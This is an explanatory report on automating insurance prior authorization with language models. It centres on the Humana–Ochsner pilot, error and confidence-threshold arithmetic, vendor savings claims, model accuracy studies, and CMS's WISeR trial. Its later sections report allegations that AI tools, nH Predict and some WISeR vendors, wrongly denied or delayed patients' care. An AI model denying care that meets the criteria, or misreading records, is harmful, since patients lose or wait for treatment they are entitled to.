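With the record shown in the table, the request could be approved instantly. Queries fill in four answers, and Ochsner's model fills in the fifth and quotes the surgeon's sentence. The surgeon confirms that answer, and the software sends the request. Humana's system finds that all five criteria are met and returns an approval number within seconds. To make the approval touchless, Ochsner would have to skip the surgeon's confirmation and Humana would have to accept the model's answer without it. This would save the surgeon's time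 but remove the last human check before the decision.

If the note says only "has done PT, not helping", the model should report that the treatment's length and dates are missing, and Ochsner's staff can ask the therapy clinic for its records before submitting. If they send the request anyway, Humana's system can pend it and request the same records, but the patient has to wait while Humana finds a gap that Ochsner could have found. If the clinic's records confirm 12 weeks of therapy, staff can add them to the request, and it may not need a physician's review.

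The request needs a human reviewer if the note reads "stopped PT after 4 wks, severe pain, further therapy not advisable". The record is complete, and under a strict rule the patient fails the criterion because she has not had 12 weeks of therapy. However, the surgeon has given a medical reason for stopping, and eight more weeks might only hurt her. Software can send the note to a nurse, who can pass it to one of the insurer's physicians, but whether to make an exception is a clinical judgment. If the software denied the request instead, the patient would have to appeal to get that judgment.

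### How do small errors add up?

The design so far gives the language model one question. Suppose instead that it reads the evidence for all five criteria, and that it reads each one correctly 97% of the time. This figure is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic, since real accuracy depends on the model, the criteria and the records. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five readings are correct is:

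0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

A model that is wrong on 3% of criteria would therefore make at least one mistake in about one in seven requests with five criteria. With ten criteria, the share of requests without a mistake would fall to 74%. To get 95% of five-criterion requests entirely right, the model would need to be about 99% accurate on each criterion.

Real errors are probably not independent, because one badly scanned page can cause several wrong answers. This clustering would raise the share of error-free requests a little above the estimated 86%. The share could range from 85%, if no two mistakes fell on the same request, to 97%, if all the mistakes fell on the same few requests, so the estimate is close to the worst case.

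Looking up the coded facts with rules would help more. If each of the four lookups is 99.9% accurate and the model reads only the therapy note, the chance of getting all five facts right rises to about 97%. This assumes that the coded data are correct, which no query can guarantee.

The mistakes would harm patients more than insurers. Suppose the software approves a request only if the model above finds that all five criteria are met. Of 1,000 patients who really meet all five, it would approve about 859 and hold back 141, because one misreading is enough to block an approval. To wrongly approve a patient who fails exactly one criterion, the model would have to misread that criterion and read the other four correctly. The probability of this is 0.03 × 0.97⁴, or 2.7%, so it would wrongly approve about 27 of 1,000 such patients.

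If the 141 patients' requests go to a nurse, most of the patients should get a correct answer after a delay, and the insurer pays for the nurse's time. If the software issues denials, all 141 get a wrong denial. This is a good technical reason to let software approve requests but leave denials to people, even if the model is equally likely to err in either direction on each criterion.

### When should the software ask for help?

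A developer can catch some of these mistakes by having the software give each answer a confidence score. The hospital or insurer sets a threshold, and requests that score above it go through automatically while those below it go to a person. A cautious way to score a whole request is to use its lowest answer score, so that high confidence on four criteria doesn't offset doubt about a fifth.

The next table uses invented numbers for 1,000 requests, of which the model misreads 140, in line with the 86% estimate. It assumes that the mistakes are concentrated among the requests where the model's confidence score is low.

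| Confidence threshold | Requests automated | Automated requests with a mistake | Requests sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 0 |
| 0.80 | 800 | 50 (6%) | 200 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 10 (2%) | 500 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 avoids 40 mistakes but sends another 300 requests to human reviewers. If each review takes 20 minutes, that is 100 hours of work, or two and a half hours for each mistake avoided, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes. An insurer might reasonably decide that this is too much work for an inexpensive scan but well worth it for major surgery, so it can set a different threshold for each service.

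A language model can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, so a score of 0.95 does not mean that the answer has a 95% chance of being right. Before choosing a threshold, someone has to compare the model's scores with the correct answers on a large set of past requests. Past decisions are an imperfect guide to the correct answers because human reviewers also made mistakes. The comparison has to be repeated when the insurer changes its criteria or the developer changes the model, since either change can make the old scores misleading.

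Even a well-chosen threshold lets through some mistakes that received high confidence scores. If reviewers look only at low-scoring requests, they will miss the 10 mistakes in the table's last row. To find them, the insurer or the hospital has to have people check a random sample of automated requests against the full record. Humana and Ochsner could raise the pilot's automation rate just by lowering a threshold, so a high rate would mean little unless they also published the error rate from such a sample.

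## How much time and manual work has automation saved so far?

Humana and Ochsner have published no results from their pilot, so any estimate of its savings has to come from similar systems. The most similar is Humana's link with athenahealth, which uses the same FHIR exchanges in another company's EHR. Ochsner's results with AI are for drug requests, while those for scans and procedures come from other hospitals and their suppliers.

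### Humana and athenahealth

In September 2026, Humana exchanged nearly 35,000 electronic transactions for prior authorization with practices that use athenahealth's software, as Pennic reported. More than 6,000 providers took part. Over 70% of the transactions needed no further documents or manual work from the practice's staff.

These numbers are small for a national system, at fewer than six transactions per provider in a month. Physicians told the AMA that they handle about 40 requests a week across all insurers. The 6,000 providers were only about 3% of the clinicians on athenahealth's network. They were using the system in September, before Humana and athenahealth announced the nationwide expansion in November, so they may have been more eager or better prepared than the practices that join later.

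The 70% also covers only the practice's side. A nurse at Humana may have reviewed some of these requests, and some may have been denied, so 70% is not the share approved without manual work on either side.

Humana was already automating its own side in May 2019, when its slides (*Prior Authorization Optimization*, 2020) reported about 35,000 electronic requests a day and "~80% automated approval". The athenahealth link therefore handled about as many transactions in a month as Humana did in a day seven years earlier. The slides don't define the 80%, which may include requests that needed little review. Becker's Spine Review reported a median approval time of zero minutes for muscle, bone and joint care in the first year of Humana's partnership with Cohere Health, so at least half of those approvals were instant. The median excludes requests that Humana didn't approve.

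Instant answers from Humana are therefore not new. The athenahealth link matters more for the work it saves at the practice, where Ochsner also has the most to gain.

### Does the count include orders that needed no approval?

It isn't clear whether the 35,000 transactions include orders that turned out to need no approval. The software first checks whether a service needs approval, according to athenahealth's *Modernizing prior authorization with athenaPayer* (2025), and the companies could count each check as a transaction.

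In an earlier pilot, Harmony Park Family Medicine, a three-physician practice in Hot Springs, Arkansas, tested the link between Humana and athenahealth. KLAS's *Using FHIR Standards to Streamline Prior Authorization Management & Improve Patient Care* (2024) reports that in 54% of the monthly determinations, the order needed no approval, and that Humana instantly approved 70% of the requests the practice sent.

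If the September count covered all orders, and 54 in every 100 needed no approval, those 54 would make up most of the 70 that went through without manual work. Automation would then have saved staff work on only 16 of the 46 orders that needed approval, or about 35%. If the count covered only orders that needed approval, the share would be the full 70%.

The higher number is more likely. At Harmony Park's rates, about 86% of all orders would have gone through without manual work (the 54% that needed no approval plus 70% of the other 46%). The reported figure is much closer to 70%, Harmony Park's rate for orders that needed approval. But performance could also have dropped as the system spread from one small practice to thousands of providers, so the companies would have to publish their definition to settle the question.

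Harmony Park's staff saved 24 hours a week, according to KLAS, a company that researches health care software. That is eight hours per physician, while physicians in the AMA's survey reported a total of 13 hours per physician for all insurers combined. Either Harmony Park had an unusually large number of Humana patients and a slow manual process, or the estimate is too high. KLAS also chose the project for an award because of its success, so its savings may not be typical.

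The case study credits electronic exchange and does not mention AI. The exchange took more than a year to prepare, and a third company, Availity, translated messages between the two systems. *Embedding Real-Time Prior Authorization into the Native EHR Workflow* (Boyter and Wilford, 2026) describes a later project in which the insurer Centene and athenahealth connected 17 health care organizations. It reports near-instant determinations, but its public summary gives no figure for the time saved.

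### Ochsner's drug requests

Latent Health's software analyzes past drug requests to predict which documents a new one will need, then finds the relevant information in the patient's record. Amy Trainor said in MedCity News' *Ochsner Health Scales AI Tool After Its Cuts Prior Authorization Time* that pharmacists no longer have to search the chart themselves. She said that more than 20,000 patients got their medication faster in one year because of the software.

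Ochsner's chief pharmacy officer, Deborah Simonson, reported the main results in Pharmacy Times' *Transforming Pharmacy Operations at Ochsner Health Through AI* (2025). In the specialty pharmacy, which handles complex and expensive drugs, staff took an average of four minutes to review a request. The insurers' approval rate was "in the mid-80% range", and Simonson's wording suggests that it had not changed much. The pharmacy handled 96% more requests a month, and the time for annual renewals fell by half.

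Ochsner Health said a review takes four to five minutes, "75% faster than industry benchmarks", but didn't name the benchmarks. If this means 75% less time, the benchmark was 16 to 20 minutes. A better comparison would be with how long Ochsner's pharmacists took before they had the tool, but neither Simonson nor the announcement gives that figure.

The increase in volume suggests a smaller saving. If the whole job took 75% less time, the same staff could handle four times as many requests, but volume only about doubled. With the same staff hours, that would mean each request took about half as much work. One likely reason for the smaller saving is that the review is only part of the work. Simonson also says that staff moved to tasks with patients, which would hide some of the saving. But if Ochsner hired more staff during this period, some of the increase had nothing to do with AI.

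These results may not carry over to surgery or scans. Drug criteria often require a diagnosis, laboratory results and a list of drugs the patient has tried, much of which is stored in coded fields. A patient with a chronic disease may also need approval for the same drug every year, so last year's request contains many of the answers. A knee replacement usually has no earlier request to copy, and the evidence for it may be in X-ray reports and therapy notes from several clinics.

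Pharmacy and medical requests overlap, because insurers often cover infused drugs as medical services, and Ochsner planned to use Latent for some of those requests too. But Trainor called pharmacy "prime for automation" and credited part of the success to Latent's focus on it. If that is right, automating requests for every kind of procedure will be harder. Ochsner's experience with Latent is good evidence that its staff will use AI for prior authorization, but much weaker evidence of how much time the Humana pilot will save.

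### Allegheny and Optum

Allegheny Health Network, a system of 14 hospitals in western Pennsylvania, has used AI on requests more like those in the Humana pilot. Its supplier, Humata Health (2025), reported that in the first month insurers approved 70% of the covered requests with no work by Allegheny's staff after a clinician placed the order. Humata's software checks whether the order needs approval, selects the clinical records, submits the request and tracks it. It passes the request to a person if the insurer denies it or wants to discuss it with a physician.

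The 70% applies only to a chosen set of billing codes, starting with certain scans and other radiology procedures. Humata did not give the number of requests or say which insurers had approved them. Its headline gives the figure as more than 70% of covered codes, which is different from a share of requests because a few common codes can account for most requests. As with athenahealth, the figure covers only the hospital's side.

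Allegheny may also be a favorable place to try this. Its parent company, Highmark Health, owns an insurer, and a hospital and an insurer with the same owner have more reason to connect their systems than Ochsner and Humana do. Highmark Ventures is also one of Humata's investors.

Humata reported that, across a wider group of more than 200,000 automated requests a year, insurers approved 96% on the first attempt. *Optum Launches AI Platform to Erase Prior Auth Friction* (Pennic, 2026) reports the same 96% among the early results for an Optum product that runs on Humata's technology. The two figures may well describe some of the same requests, so they should not count as independent successes.

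Optum also reported 45% fewer "manual touches" and an 80% increase in "processing efficiency". These may be the same result expressed in two ways, because if each request takes 45% less manual work, the same staff can handle about 80% more requests (1 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.8). Optum's separate tool for insurers cut review time by 56%. Pennic does not say how many requests any of these results are based on, or describe the process Optum used for comparison.

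R1, a company that manages billing for hospitals, moved to buy Humata in August 2026, betting on its record with preapprovals, according to *R1 drills down on AI prior authorizations with Humata buy* (Hughes, 2026). The move suggests confidence in Humata but provides no data on time saved.

### Where do the 14 minutes come from?

Trainor's interview with TechTarget includes a more general estimate, that electronic prior authorization saves providers 14 minutes per transaction. It comes from CAQH, an industry group that surveys insurers and providers about their paperwork. CAQH (2026) has since raised the estimate to 15 minutes, the time a medical provider saves by using the X12 278 format instead of fax, email or mail.

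This survey has a much broader base than the suppliers' results. More than 600 provider organizations and insurers took part in the latest edition, and the insurers covered 63% of insured people (CAQH, 2025). But it measures savings from electronic exchange, which predate today's AI. The 2016 edition already reported 20 minutes for a manual request and six for an electronic one (HIT Consultant, 2017). The pilot shouldn't get credit for those 14 minutes on any request that Ochsner already sends electronically.

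AI could save more time. CAQH (2020) explained in a footnote to its 2018 edition that its estimates covered only the labor of conducting a transaction, not the time spent gathering information. If the newer editions use the same method, the 15 minutes exclude searching the patient's chart, the part a language model is best suited to shorten.

Electronic exchange alone could free roughly four and a half of the 13 hours a week that a physician and staff now spend on prior authorization. This assumes that 18 of the physician's 40 weekly requests are manual, based on the 45% manual share that AHIP (2025) found for medical services, and that electronic exchange saves 15 minutes on each, as CAQH estimates. The true saving would differ because the 40 requests include drugs, while CAQH's estimate is for medical services.

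So far, surveys of doctors and therapists show little sign that automation has saved them time. Insurers handled 40% of prior authorizations fully electronically in CAQH's latest report, up from 31% two years earlier, yet the AMA's estimate of the time spent on them stayed at 13 hours a week across its last two surveys. Physical therapists report that the work has become slower. A survey by their professional association (APTA, 2025) found that more of them spent 11 to 30 minutes, or 31 to 60 minutes, on an initial request than in 2022. The largest increase was in Medicare Advantage, where the share spending 11 to 30 minutes rose by 7.4 percentage points.

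A simple explanation for why the survey numbers have not fallen is that few practices have the new tools. CAQH reports that only 20% of providers have begun work on the new FHIR APIs and only a quarter use AI, mainly for administrative tasks such as eligibility checks and note-taking. The AMA and APTA both campaign on prior authorization, and their members' estimates may be too high, but that bias would probably affect every edition of a survey in a similar way, so it does not easily explain the lack of a decline.

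### What were the results compared with?

The table puts the main results next to the comparison behind each one.

| Setting | Number of cases | Main result | Compared with | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humana and athenahealth, September 2026 | Nearly 35,000 transactions | Over 70% needed no further work by the practice | Nothing | The companies, through Pennic |
| Harmony Park, 2024 | One practice with three physicians | 24 staff hours saved a week | Its earlier manual process | KLAS |
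| Ochsner and Latent, 2025 | More than 20,000 patients in a year | Reviews of four to five minutes | Unnamed industry benchmarks | Ochsner |
| Allegheny and Humata, 2025 | Not stated | 70% approved without work by hospital staff | Nothing | Humata |
| Optum's early users, 2026 | Not stated | 45% fewer manual touches | Not described | Optum, through Pennic |
| CAQH Index, 2025 edition | More than 600 organizations | 15 minutes saved per request | Fax, email or mail | CAQH |

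Most of these figures come from a company that sells the tool or a customer that helped develop it. They may be accurate, but companies choose which customers and months to publicize. An industry average is also a poor substitute for a control group, because a hospital that buys AI early may already have had better records and more experienced staff than most.

RTI, a nonprofit research institute, used a stronger design to study electronic prior authorization without AI. It analyzed more than 40,000 transactions from participating insurers and compared each provider's volume, approval rates and processing times before and after the provider adopted the electronic system. These records are more reliable than a manager's memory, but other changes can still distort the comparison. In the pilot, for example, Humana's cuts to its approval requirements mean that the remaining requests are harder.

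RTI also surveyed providers and their staff, but the respondents were volunteers and had not necessarily carried out the transactions. Users of electronic systems tend to report less work. Pecci, writing for HealthLeaders, reported that 54% had fewer phone calls and 58% had fewer faxes.

### Are the easy requests automated first?

Allegheny started with scans and Ochsner with drugs. This is a sensible way to introduce a new tool, but it is likely to make early rates higher than later ones. It also means the share of requests a tool handles can be much larger than the share of work it saves.

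Suppose a hospital has 100 requests. Seventy are simple and take five minutes each, and 30 are hard and take 55 minutes each. The average is 20 minutes, about the same as in the AMA's survey. If AI handles all the simple requests, the hospital can truthfully report that 70% need no manual work, but the staff save only 350 of their 2,000 minutes, or 17.5%.

The numbers are invented, and the real gap between simple and hard requests may be smaller, but the example shows why staff hours are a better measure for the pilot than a touchless rate. A tool that cuts each hard request from 55 minutes to 30 could help Ochsner more than one that handles every simple request by itself. In this example, the first tool would save 750 minutes, more than twice as much as the second, even though its touchless rate would be zero.

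### Do patients get care sooner?

Saving staff time does not always shorten the patient's wait. MedCity News described Ochsner's four to five minutes as "approval time", but Ochsner called it review time in its announcement, meaning the time its staff spend working on a request. If a pharmacist finishes a review 15 minutes sooner and the insurer then takes two days to answer, the patient gets the drug at most 15 minutes sooner.

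Patients gain much more if requests have been piling up. Trainor told MedCity News that the specialty pharmacy had been overwhelmed with prior authorization work. In a pharmacy with a week's backlog, doubling the number of requests staff can handle could save each patient several days. The 96% increase in volume may therefore matter more to patients than the four-minute review. Ochsner says treatment starts sooner, which is plausible, but it has not published how many days sooner.

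The Harmony Park result is closer to what patients experience. athenahealth reported that the average turnaround there fell from multiple days to about one day. This covers only the wait for a decision, and the patient still needs an appointment. Patients could have a scan a few days earlier if the clinic waits for approval before booking it. The scan wouldn't happen sooner if the clinic books it while the request is pending and the first opening is in three weeks.

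## Could automation lead to wrong denials or wrong approvals?

Automation could lead Humana to deny care that meets its coverage criteria or approve care that does not. Pifer Parduhn did not report an error rate for the pilot, so the evidence comes from tests of language models, records of denials and appeals, and WISeR, a federal trial of AI-assisted prior authorization that began in January 2026.

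The invented knee replacement shows how each kind of error could arise.

| Error | How it could happen | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| A missed fact | The model overlooks a therapy record in a scanned letter | The patient, who waits, and the staff who send the request again |
| An invented or misread fact | The model takes therapy on the left knee for therapy on the right | The patient if it blocks an approval, Humana if it produces one |
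| Wrong or outdated criteria | The software asks for 12 weeks of therapy after Humana has reduced the requirement to six | Every patient who had between six and 12 weeks |
| A suggestion accepted unread | A reviewer confirms "criterion not met" without opening the note | The patient, who has to appeal |
| An approval outside the criteria | The model assumes that the patient finished a course of therapy she had abandoned | Humana, which pays, and perhaps the patient, who has surgery she did not need |

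A mistake in the criteria affects the most people, and keeping criteria current is a lot of work. According to Becker's *Major insurers share prior authorization requirements for just 14% of services*, a study of Aetna, Humana and UnitedHealthcare found that only 14% of the procedure codes that needed approval from at least one of them needed it from all three. A hospital's tool therefore has to follow several sets of rules that change separately.

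Software can also apply an unsound criterion perfectly, and so refuse the wrong patients while scoring 100% on a test of accuracy.

### How accurately do language models apply coverage criteria?

The most informative recent test comes from South Korea. In *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, Seo, Kim and Kim (2026) gave six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the national insurer's written rules on drugs for three gynecologic cancers. For each of 74 drug regimens, they wrote three fictional cases: one patient who met every condition, one who clearly failed at least one, and one who could not be judged because a necessary fact was missing. Each model judged all 222 cases three times, and its majority answer for each case counted.

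The six models classified between 77.9% and 88.7% of the cases correctly. When no facts were missing, they correctly classified 93% to 99% of the eligible patients and 87% to 97% of the ineligible ones. When a fact was missing, they detected the gap only 45% to 70% of the time. Of their 444 answers on these incomplete cases, 188 wrongly classified the patient as eligible and only eight wrongly classified the patient as ineligible. Telling the models to check each condition step by step made no significant difference.

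In the knee example, this would mean counting "has done PT, not helping" as 12 completed weeks of PT. A model that regularly made this error would approve too many requests, whereas most doctors fear that AI will deny too many.

The result may not transfer directly to Humana. A third of the test cases lacked a fact by design, so overall accuracy at a real hospital would be different. The models also received the facts as a tidy list instead of having to find them in notes, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Human reviewers are not a perfect standard either. The cancer specialists and an insurance review nurse who checked the 222 cases initially disagreed on 11 of them.

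Models have done better at writing requests. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), three commercial models wrote letters for 45 physician-validated scenarios. The models' average scores were above 97%, and the evaluation detected no invented clinical facts. These results are encouraging for the work the pilot automates at Ochsner, but a prepared scenario is much easier to work from than years of notes. The letters also needed six kinds of administrative information that a model would have to get from other systems.

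Errors can enter earlier, when a model converts an insurer's written policy into rules for a computer. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026) examined such rules for seven insurance plans. In 73.5% of the incorrect cases, a rule applied but had the wrong logic because the model left out a relevant attribute, often one that came late in a long list. In the other 26.5%, the model wrote too few rules, and none applied. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often the rules failed. They suggest that an expert checking a new rule should look for missing conditions, which are harder to spot than wrong ones.

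Prior authorization requests can also leave out a doctor's uncertainty about the diagnosis. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) gives the example of a patient whose symptoms have a 70% probability of coming from acid reflux or muscle pain. If the insurer's software receives the full list of possible diagnoses, it calculates a 5.57% risk and approves the request. If it receives only the diagnoses that the doctor's office coded, it can deny the request. This can happen even when the diagnosis and the coverage rule are both correct, because the request omits the less likely but more dangerous explanation that made the doctor order the test.

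*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could complete tasks from start to finish in a simulation of 20 health care applications with a handbook of 1,290 documents. The 75 tasks included 25 requests from hospitals and 25 reviews at insurers, and each agent tried every task three times. The best agent on insurer reviews succeeded in 41.3% of its attempts, and the best on hospital requests succeeded in 29.3%.

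An attempt failed if any required part was wrong, so a failed review did not always mean a wrong coverage decision. The agents ran on models that are now outdated, and current ones would probably score higher. The best reviewing agent solved 10 of the 25 reviews every time and never solved 14, so rerunning a failed review would rarely have helped.

Average accuracy can also hide differences in error rates between groups of patients. *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction* cites an earlier study in which language models recommended invasive treatment more often for patients who were Black, LGBTQIA+ or homeless. That study was about treatment, so coverage decisions may show a different pattern or none. An insurer would detect any disparity only if it compared error rates between groups.

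### What do appeals say about denials?

People usually use appeals to judge how often insurers are wrong now, since tests on invented cases can't show that. Medicare Advantage insurers decided about 53 million requests in 2024 and denied roughly 4.1 million, or nearly 8%, according to KFF. Patients and doctors appealed only about 11.5% of the denials. Insurers overturned 81% of the appealed denials, the health magazine POZ reported.

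The reversal rate of about 81% covers only appealed denials, so it doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong. Out of 1,000 denials, people would appeal about 115, and the insurers would reverse about 93. Nobody checks the other 885. From this rate alone, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9%, if all 885 were correct, to 98%, if all were mistakes.

How well appeals reflect the true rate of wrong denials depends on which denials people appeal. Doctors are more likely to spend time on a case they expect to win, which would make appealed denials more likely to be wrong than the average denial. But some patients with strong cases don't appeal because, as physicians told the AMA, they can't wait, and this would have the opposite effect.

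A reversal doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. If the doctor sends a missing therapy note with the appeal, the insurer may have been right both to deny the original request and to approve the appeal. The patient has still waited for care that met the criteria. This is the kind of denial an AI tool at Ochsner could most plausibly prevent.

Health plans lose nearly half of the cases that reach independent medical review, according to a study listed in Becker's *Humana's insurance leader is retiring* (2025). Few disputes get that far, so this rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary denials are wrong.

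Humana has tended to require more approvals per member than most large Medicare Advantage insurers and to deny a smaller share of the requests, according to KFF's analyses. One would expect a low denial rate from an insurer that requires approval for many routine services, and the low rate doesn't show that its denials are correct. The company-wide rates that Humana has published since 2026 don't show this either. If the pilot lowered Humana's denial rate at Ochsner, that could mean fewer wrong denials, more wrong approvals, or both.

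### The dispute over rehabilitation stays

An average can also hide high denial rates for particular kinds of care. In October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers handled requests for care after a hospital stay, such as time in a nursing home or a rehabilitation hospital. The staff found that in 2022 Humana denied these requests at more than 16 times its overall denial rate. Its denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients who are still seriously ill, rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022.

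These findings show how often Humana denied requests, but not how many denials were wrong or whether an algorithm caused them. Long stays are expensive and the need for them is often debatable, so even careful reviewers would probably deny them more often than scans.

The claim about an algorithm comes from *Barrows v. Humana*, a lawsuit that Humana members filed in federal court in Kentucky in December 2023. They allege that Humana used a tool called nH Predict to cut off coverage for rehabilitation that their doctors considered necessary. The tool, made by naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing the patient with others in a large database. One plaintiff, JoAnne Barrows, was 86 and had been told to put no weight on her broken leg for six weeks. According to the complaint, Humana stopped paying for her rehabilitation after about two weeks.

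Humana replied publicly that it keeps a "human in the loop" whenever it uses AI, and that it bases decisions on patients' needs, clinicians' judgment and CMS guidelines. It also asked the court to dismiss the case. The court appears to have let at least part of it go forward in 2025, but letting a lawsuit proceed does not settle whether its allegations are true. For the reasons above, a high reversal rate on appeal would not prove the tool's error rate either.

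Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026) write in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* that reported instances of AI-assisted blanket denials have increased in recent years, particularly in Medicare Advantage. The increase could reflect more such denials or more attention to them.

nH Predict also does a different job from the system in the knee example. It predicts a length of stay from similar patients, whereas a tool that checks criteria looks for facts about this patient. Someone who recovers slowly might meet every criterion for staying in rehabilitation and still exceed the prediction. No available account connects nH Predict to the Ochsner pilot. The dispute would become much more relevant if the pilot covered rehabilitation stays and used predictions of this kind.

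### What happened in WISeR?

WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, is the largest public test of AI in prior authorization so far. CMS started it in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and plans to run it until the end of 2031. It covers 13 services in traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly. Officials consider these services prone to fraud or overuse, and they include spinal steroid injections and knee arthroscopy for arthritis.

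CMS chose six technology companies, one for each state. A doctor who wants advance approval submits the patient's records, usually through the company's web portal. Doctors can skip the request but then face a review later, according to Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025). CMS promised before the launch that a "qualified human clinician" would review every request before a denial, according to KFF Health News' *AI Will Soon Have a Say in Approving or Denying Medicare Treatments*.

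#### How the companies earn money

The companies receive a percentage of the savings from their reviews. Hanson reported in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that CMS calculates the payment from requests that "did not result in a paid claim". The contractors that normally process Medicare claims are paid for the cost of their reviews, so they gain nothing from a denial.

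CMS says it prohibits payments tied to denial rates and that its safeguards remove any incentive to deny appropriate care. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and low scores for speed and accuracy reduce its pay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for records about WISeR, found that low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. EFF argues that the companies therefore still have a reason to deny care.

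The appeals rule also has little effect if few people appeal. At the Medicare Advantage rates above, a company would lose its payment for about 93 of every 1,000 denials and keep its payment for the rest, including any wrong denials that nobody challenged. Appeals may be more common in WISeR, but the company would still have little financial reason to look for its own unchallenged mistakes.

#### Delays and suspected errors

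The launch went badly. About a month before it, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, warned CMS that its software would not be fully functional or fully tested. According to EFF, Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. It missed the January 5 deadline for its portal, then missed the extended deadline of February 5 that CMS had given it. In New Jersey, where the company was supposed to decide within three days, CMS found 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days.

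Hospitals in Washington reported similar waits. The University of Washington's medical system waited an average of 15 to 20 days for answers, and almost 100 of its patients were waiting for spinal injections in April, according to the Office of Senator Cantwell. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days, according to internal reports that EFF obtained.

Many of these delays had little to do with the quality of the AI. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* attributed some to the Ohio portal and others to a billing mismatch in Arizona, where Medicare refused to pay doctors who already had approval. This distinction doesn't help a patient in pain, but it matters when judging what a language model can do.

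Other complaints do resemble errors in reading records. In Tahir's June 2026 report, which Local News Matters also carried, an Arizona doctor described a request for a neck injection that was denied on the grounds that the patient was not eligible for procedures in the middle of the back. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the denial cited numbness. Software is known to misread notes by missing a "no" before a symptom.

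Doctors suspect that AI caused these denials, but a hurried person could have made either mistake. The companies say that people make the final decisions. Humata Health runs the Oklahoma reviews and also supplies Allegheny. Its chief executive, Jeremy Friese, said he had not heard of any AI hallucinations. If the doctors' accounts are accurate, a required human review failed to catch a plain factual error in both cases, whether AI or a person made it.

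Friese also said that requests get an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval. This figure is more useful than most that suppliers publish, because it covers only patients who should be approved. It also means the other 12% do not get an immediate answer.

#### The government's reply

Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS center that runs WISeR, said the program "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care." He said the payment backlogs were being resolved. When Tahir asked about suspected AI errors, Sutton said only that CMS appreciated feedback and would use it to help providers understand the process.

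CMS had been more critical in private. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of more than 800 pages of records in October. Among them, Hanson found letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. CMS told Virtix Health, the company for Washington, that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the program's guidance. According to EFF, Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, and Virtix and one other company issued more than 20,000 denials combined.

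A high denial rate could be appropriate for services that CMS chose because it thinks doctors overuse them. Hanson points out that the letters do not show that patients lost care they needed. Genzeon, the New Jersey company, accepted full responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, in Arizona, said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews.

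In July, the Senate voted along party lines to defeat an attempt to end WISeR (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Opponents will have another chance to end it when the temporary law that funds the government expires on December 11.

#### Did it reduce unnecessary care?

The best later data come from Neprash and Barnett, who published a study in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. They used health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country during WISeR's first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarized the changes:

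| Services | WISeR states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections in the spine | Down 7% | Up 14% |
| Other services in WISeR | Down 22% | Down 4% |
| Services planned for WISeR but never included | Down 2% | Up 5% |

If doctors in the six states had been cutting back for some other reason, the services in the last row would probably have fallen sharply too, but the study found no significant change in them. So the approval requirement very likely caused most of the drop.

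The study doesn't show whether the missing procedures were wasteful. Some may only have been delayed, since patients still waiting for an answer in March had not yet had their injections. The effect faded in the second quarter, which is consistent with delays but also with doctors learning how to get requests approved. The study measured the effect of requiring approval at all and did not compare AI with human reviewers, so it offers no evidence that AI was better or worse at identifying unnecessary procedures.

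#### How much does this say about the Humana pilot?

WISeR introduced prior authorization where there had been almost none. In 2023, less than 1% of traditional Medicare's spending on Part B, which pays for doctors' services and outpatient care, required it, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. Even a perfect system would have given those doctors more work and longer waits. Humana's members already need prior authorization, so automating existing requests could shorten their wait. The total delay and the fall in procedures under WISeR are therefore poor predictors of what will happen at Ochsner.

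Ochsner's AI also works inside the health system's own EHR, whereas doctors under WISeR send records to a company they did not choose. A radiology practice in Oklahoma told Tahir that reviewers had asked for images that were already in the file. A direct connection between Ochsner and Humana might prevent some of these requests if Humana's reviewers look at what they receive.

Humana's financial incentives only partly match those of the companies in WISeR. Humana keeps the money it saves by covering less care, and a WISeR company keeps a share of such savings, but Humana also has to keep its members and its contract with Ochsner. No public information shows whether any supplier in the pilot earns more from denials. This would be worth knowing because many insurers already hire technology firms to make these decisions for their Medicare Advantage plans, as the USC Schaeffer Center notes.

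The lessons from launching WISeR do apply to the pilot. Software that works in a demonstration may not be ready on the launch date, and requests it can't handle still need enough people to review them. Ochsner and Humana can start with a few services and keep the old process running, which WISeR's fixed start date made difficult.

### Is it enough that only a person may deny?

Insurers and suppliers often promise that AI can approve a request but only a person can deny it. Under that rule, a fact the software misses should cause a delay instead of a denial.

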